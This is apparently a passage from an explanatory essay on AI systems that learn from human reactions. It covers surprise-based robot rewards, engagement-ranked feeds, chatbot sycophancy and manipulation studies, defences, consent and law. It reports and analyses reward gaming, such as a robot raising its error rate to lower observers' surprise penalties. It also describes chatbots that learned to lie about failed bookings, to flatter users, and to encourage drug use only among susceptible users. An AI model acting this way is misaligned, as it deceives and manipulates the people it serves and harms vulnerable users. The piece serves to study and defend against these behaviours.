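Lowering expectations may sound like the least likely of these routes, but a simple penalty is enough to make it pay. Suppose a robot loses points equal to observers' Shannon surprise at each of its errors, and nothing else affects its score. The observers watch for long enough to learn its true error rate, q. Each error then costs −log₂ q bits. Since a share q of its actions are errors, the average penalty per action is

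−q log₂ q

| Error rate | Surprise at each error | Average penalty per action |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.64 bits | 0.11 bits |
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.33 bits |
| 37% | 1.43 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | 0.26 bits |
| 95% | 0.07 bits | 0.07 bits |

If a robot loses points according to how much its failures surprise people, one that fails 95 per cent of the time can score better than one that fails 2 per cent of the time, because people come to expect its failures. A robot that always fails loses no points.

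The penalty peaks at an error rate of about 37 per cent. If a new robot starts by getting half its actions wrong, cutting its errors to 45 per cent raises the penalty from 0.50 to 0.52 bits, while increasing its errors lowers the penalty. A learning method that follows small improvements in the score would therefore train this robot to make more errors.

The incentive depends on how many future actions the robot's training takes into account. The observers' expectations hardly change over the next few actions, so each error adds about the same penalty whatever the robot does, and fewer errors are always better over that period. A robot that already works well would also incur a large penalty while switching to frequent errors, which a robot that starts out bad would avoid. If the good robot jumped from 2 to 95 per cent errors and the observers took 50 actions to adjust, it would incur about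 260 extra bits of penalty in the meantime and need roughly 6,000 more actions to make up for them.

Some obvious repairs fail. If the robot also loses points when people are surprised by its successes, the penalty becomes symmetrical, and a 98 per cent error rate scores the same as a 2 per cent one. Measuring disappointment instead of surprise has the same flaw. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, an observer who knows the error rate, q, expects 1 − q and is disappointed by that amount when the robot fails. The average disappointment is therefore q(1 − q), which is about 0.02 at a 2 per cent error rate and 0.01 at 99 per cent.

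The robot needs a signal that depends on the outcome itself, regardless of how much people expected it. If every error also adds a fixed penalty c, the average penalty becomes q(c − log₂ q), and getting everything right scores better than getting everything wrong. If c is small, a robot with a high error rate can still improve its score by making more errors. If c is above about 1.44 bits, reducing errors always improves the score. The fixed penalty could come from counting broken glasses, tracking how often the owner has to move a glass, or occasionally asking the owner whether a glass is in the right place.

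Real ErrPs depend on more than surprise, so a decoder's output would not follow this formula exactly. Stewardson and Sambrook's experiment with shocks suggested that the brain also registers whether an outcome is worse than expected, and attention matters too. But a response to an outcome that is worse than expected still depends on what the person expects. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on a robot. The live ErrP experiments were brief, and the larger robot studies replayed old recordings, so nobody's expectations could adjust to the robot.

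### Feeds that learn from engagement

The closest evidence comes from clicks, replies, ratings and simulated users, rather than from facial expressions or brain activity. Social media companies have the most experience of optimising for reactions. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared that ranking with what people said they wanted. For 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations)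 and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24) than the most recent ones. They also made readers feel angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier, so the algorithm seems to favor emotional arousal of any kind.

Users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted to see its political tweets less (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The audit covers a single moment, so it shows that the ranking favoured provocative tweets but not whether the ranking changed anyone.

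A newer study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, helps to explain the gap. It examined the feeds of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) and found that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, this happens because the algorithm gives a reply far more weight than a like. People mostly follow accounts that share their values, and they like plenty of posts they agree with. They reply much less often, and many of their replies are to posts they object to.

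Suppose a feed's algorithm gives a like 1 point and a reply 20. If someone likes 20 posts they agree with and writes 2 angry replies, the likes earn 20 points and the replies earn 40, so the feed fills with more of what made the person angry. At first, the algorithm only misreads the person by counting an objection as interest. But if the feed keeps showing these posts because objections score well, it is also provoking the objections.

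The two accounts of this study differ on how the researchers measured users' values. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a survey, while the Fast Company article describes a comparison between the feed and the values users expressed in their posts. A survey would be the better guide to users' considered judgement, since people write posts for an audience.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether such a feed also changes what people think. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction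 by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. If so, removing a system may not undo the changes it has made. The experiment found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties. It does not show that the algorithm changed people's opinions *because* doing so raised engagement. The change may have been a side effect of the posts it promoted.

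### Chatbots that learn from approval

In a simulation, researchers can see more directly what a system learns from its reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained language model on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

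In another setting, users told the chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then reduced the share of such users to 2 per cent, and the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the rest sensible advice.

If a harmful reply gains 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 from anyone else, giving it to everyone lowers the average score by 0.96, but giving it only to the susceptible 2 per cent raises the average by 0.02. A chatbot therefore scores highest if it can tell the two groups apart. The users' descriptions of themselves contained hints about their character, and the result held even when users did not describe themselves outright as gullible.

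These users were language models following instructions, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment shows that a chatbot may learn to encourage users to take drugs even if few of them reward it for doing so, but it doesn't measure how many real people would.

A milder case occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy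 in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' ratings and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. The case is good evidence that considered judgement can reveal a problem that ratings don't show. The evidence that ratings caused the problem is weaker, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that separated their effects.

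Two papers from late 2026 suggest that training on people's approval is only partly responsible for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any training on preferences, they already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, these models learned from fixed sets of preference data and did not repeatedly adapt to live users, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did to simulated ones.

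*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user deserved correction. In three large sets of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate. But when a user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while annotators on a project designed to study diverse values favoured the less agreeable answer by 2. People may be easier to flatter when choosing an answer for themselves than when asked to judge one.

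The same paper found that showing a model a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This effect did not require training on the user's reactions. A household robot that remembers its owner's opinions might therefore start to flatter them even if nobody rewards it for making them smile.

### Rewards that the system can influence

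Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the general problem mathematically. They let the reward for an action depend on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a changes both the outside situation s and the state of mind:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here T is the probability that s and θ will become s′ and θ′. In the example of the surprised observers, θ would be the error rate they have come to expect.

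A system that learns from reactions as they occur tries to make this total large:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Because the person judges each step as they are at that time, the system can gain by making them easier to please.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, two exposures break even and three come out ahead, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Bob will then sincerely approve, so asking him afterwards would not reveal the problem.

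Someone has to decide which Bob's opinion counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find fault with all of them.

| Whose judgement the system follows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to make them easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any influence that ends in approval pays |
| The person's at the start | Old preferences become locked in |
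| That of the person they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them to change for the better, and some bad influence can still pay |
| The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's at this moment, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| That of one version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the version |
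| Every version's, so that none is worse off than without the system | Often only inaction qualifies |

A system that follows a person's first wishes can end up pushing them toward something they no longer want. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him after he had come to hate poetry.

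The mathematics also provides no way to distinguish good influence from bad. A robot that coaxed its owner into enjoying vegetables could produce the same numbers as the one that converted Bob. Most people would approve of the vegetables, but their approval would depend on a view about health and honesty that the equations don't include. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

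### How well the defences work

One defence is to check reactions against considered judgement. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them. The re-ranked tweets were less angry, mostly because the re-ranking dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The re-ranking could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a real feed might do better. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without narrowing the range of political views.

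Other researchers let people set the goal directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users weight values, and a program that ranks posts to match. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected the values they wanted. According to Stanford, Epstein warns that such a feed might do little more than echo a person's tastes. A platform can also change the ranking without asking users for their values. Northwestern (2026) reports that a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform just as much.

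People's considered judgement is a better check when the system has had little chance to shape it. Bob's opinion before his conversion is therefore a better check than his opinion after it. Before a robot arrives, its owner could write down how they want the kitchen run, then review the list every few months after inspecting the cupboards. They should still be free to change their mind, or the list will lock in their old habits.

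A second defence limits how hard the system optimises. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀, which Wang and colleagues also mention, the best policy gives each reply y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original chatbot gives a manipulative reply once in 10,000 times, and that reply earns 10 points more than any other. With β = 1, the trained chatbot will give it 69 per cent of the time. With β = 2, the figure is 1.5 per cent. But the penalty holds back a rare and excellent reply just as firmly. It buys safety by giving up some of the benefit of training, and nobody knows the right β in advance.

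Another way to limit a system is to train it to look only a short way ahead. This would stop the robot that fails reliably and the one that converts Bob, but not clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust later. The simulated chatbot learned to lie about bookings even though its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

Developers can also filter the training data. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove conversations that looked harmful. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety examples helped even less. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, the chatbot still behaved badly with susceptible users, although its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity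 improved.

That last result is relevant to a third defence, which is to keep some signals out of training and use them only to check the system. The check has to cover the people and situations in which the system could gain by misbehaving. Suppose satisfaction is 8 out of 10 for everyone, and a new version cuts it to 2 for the most vulnerable 2 per cent. The average falls only to 7.88, a change that could easily be mistaken for noise. A developer who reads a sample of conversations with vulnerable users has a better chance of noticing the problem. A held-out signal also loses its value if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on it, because they are then optimising for that signal too.

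For a household robot, the most promising defence is to let a reaction trigger a question, as in Stiber and colleagues' experiment, and nothing more. If the robot learns only from the answer, it gets no reward for causing or preventing a flinch. The designer must also avoid penalising the robot for each question, since it could then avoid the penalty by preventing flinches. The robot should also ask at random times, because owners who are used to its mistakes will no longer flinch at them. Answers can still be wrong, and owners cannot report a broken glass they have not found, so someone still has to check the robot's work directly.

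### People who fake their reactions

People can exaggerate a grimace to get their way, and if the system trains on it, the false reaction can keep affecting the system's behavior. Williams and colleagues point out that some users may deliberately reward harmful replies. If the system adapts to each person, someone could train it, on purpose or by accident, to behave badly only with them.

Limiting how much any one person's reactions count would reduce the damage, but it would also give less weight to someone with a serious complaint. Asking the person a question works better here too, because faking a grimace then gets them only a chance to say what they want, which they could already do.

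### Consent to signals that people cannot withhold

People who agree to wear electrodes cannot choose whether each error they notice produces an ErrP. Their consent therefore has to cover reactions they cannot foresee, and it means little unless they can switch the recording off and still use the robot.

Telling people why their reactions are being recorded can make those reactions less natural. To avoid this, Cui and colleagues obtained consent first but explained the purpose only at the end of the session. This is reasonable for a short experiment, but a robot in someone's home has no end of session. Guests and children may never have consented at all. Someone who agrees to let a robot read their facial reactions has also not necessarily agreed to let it learn how to change them.

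### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about their physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The exception might cover a robot arm that stops when a worker looks frightened, but probably not one that learns where to put the pans from a chef's frowns.

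Outside those places, the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses, and Article 50 requires the deployer of such a system to inform the people exposed to it. But the definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in their private lives, so a robot's owner would have no duty under Article 50 to warn a dinner guest. Recital 18 classes surprise as an emotion, but pain and fatigue as physical states. It is less clear whether a decoder infers an emotion if it estimates only whether someone noticed an error.

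Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban might cover a chatbot that encouraged vulnerable people to take drugs, but it almost certainly would not cover a robot that merely taught its owner to expect little of it.

Several US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, but they define it differently. California's definition covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it doesn't cover surprise that a camera infers from a face. Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. Montana's excludes downstream physical effects and names pupil dilation as one of them. Colorado protects neural data as a kind of biological data, which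 its statute limits to data used or intended for identifying people, so a company that used ErrPs only to train a robot could argue that the law doesn't cover them.

Colorado and Connecticut generally require consent before a company processes sensitive data, whereas California gives people a right to limit some uses of it. These laws mainly govern how companies collect, use and share the data, and contain few rules for a system that uses lawfully collected reactions to learn how to produce more of them.

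UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, comes closer to addressing that problem. It calls for explicit consent, transparency, and government regulation of products that may influence behaviour or foster addiction, and it warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It is not binding, so a company that trained a robot on its owner's brain signals would have to follow it only where national law imposed the same requirements.
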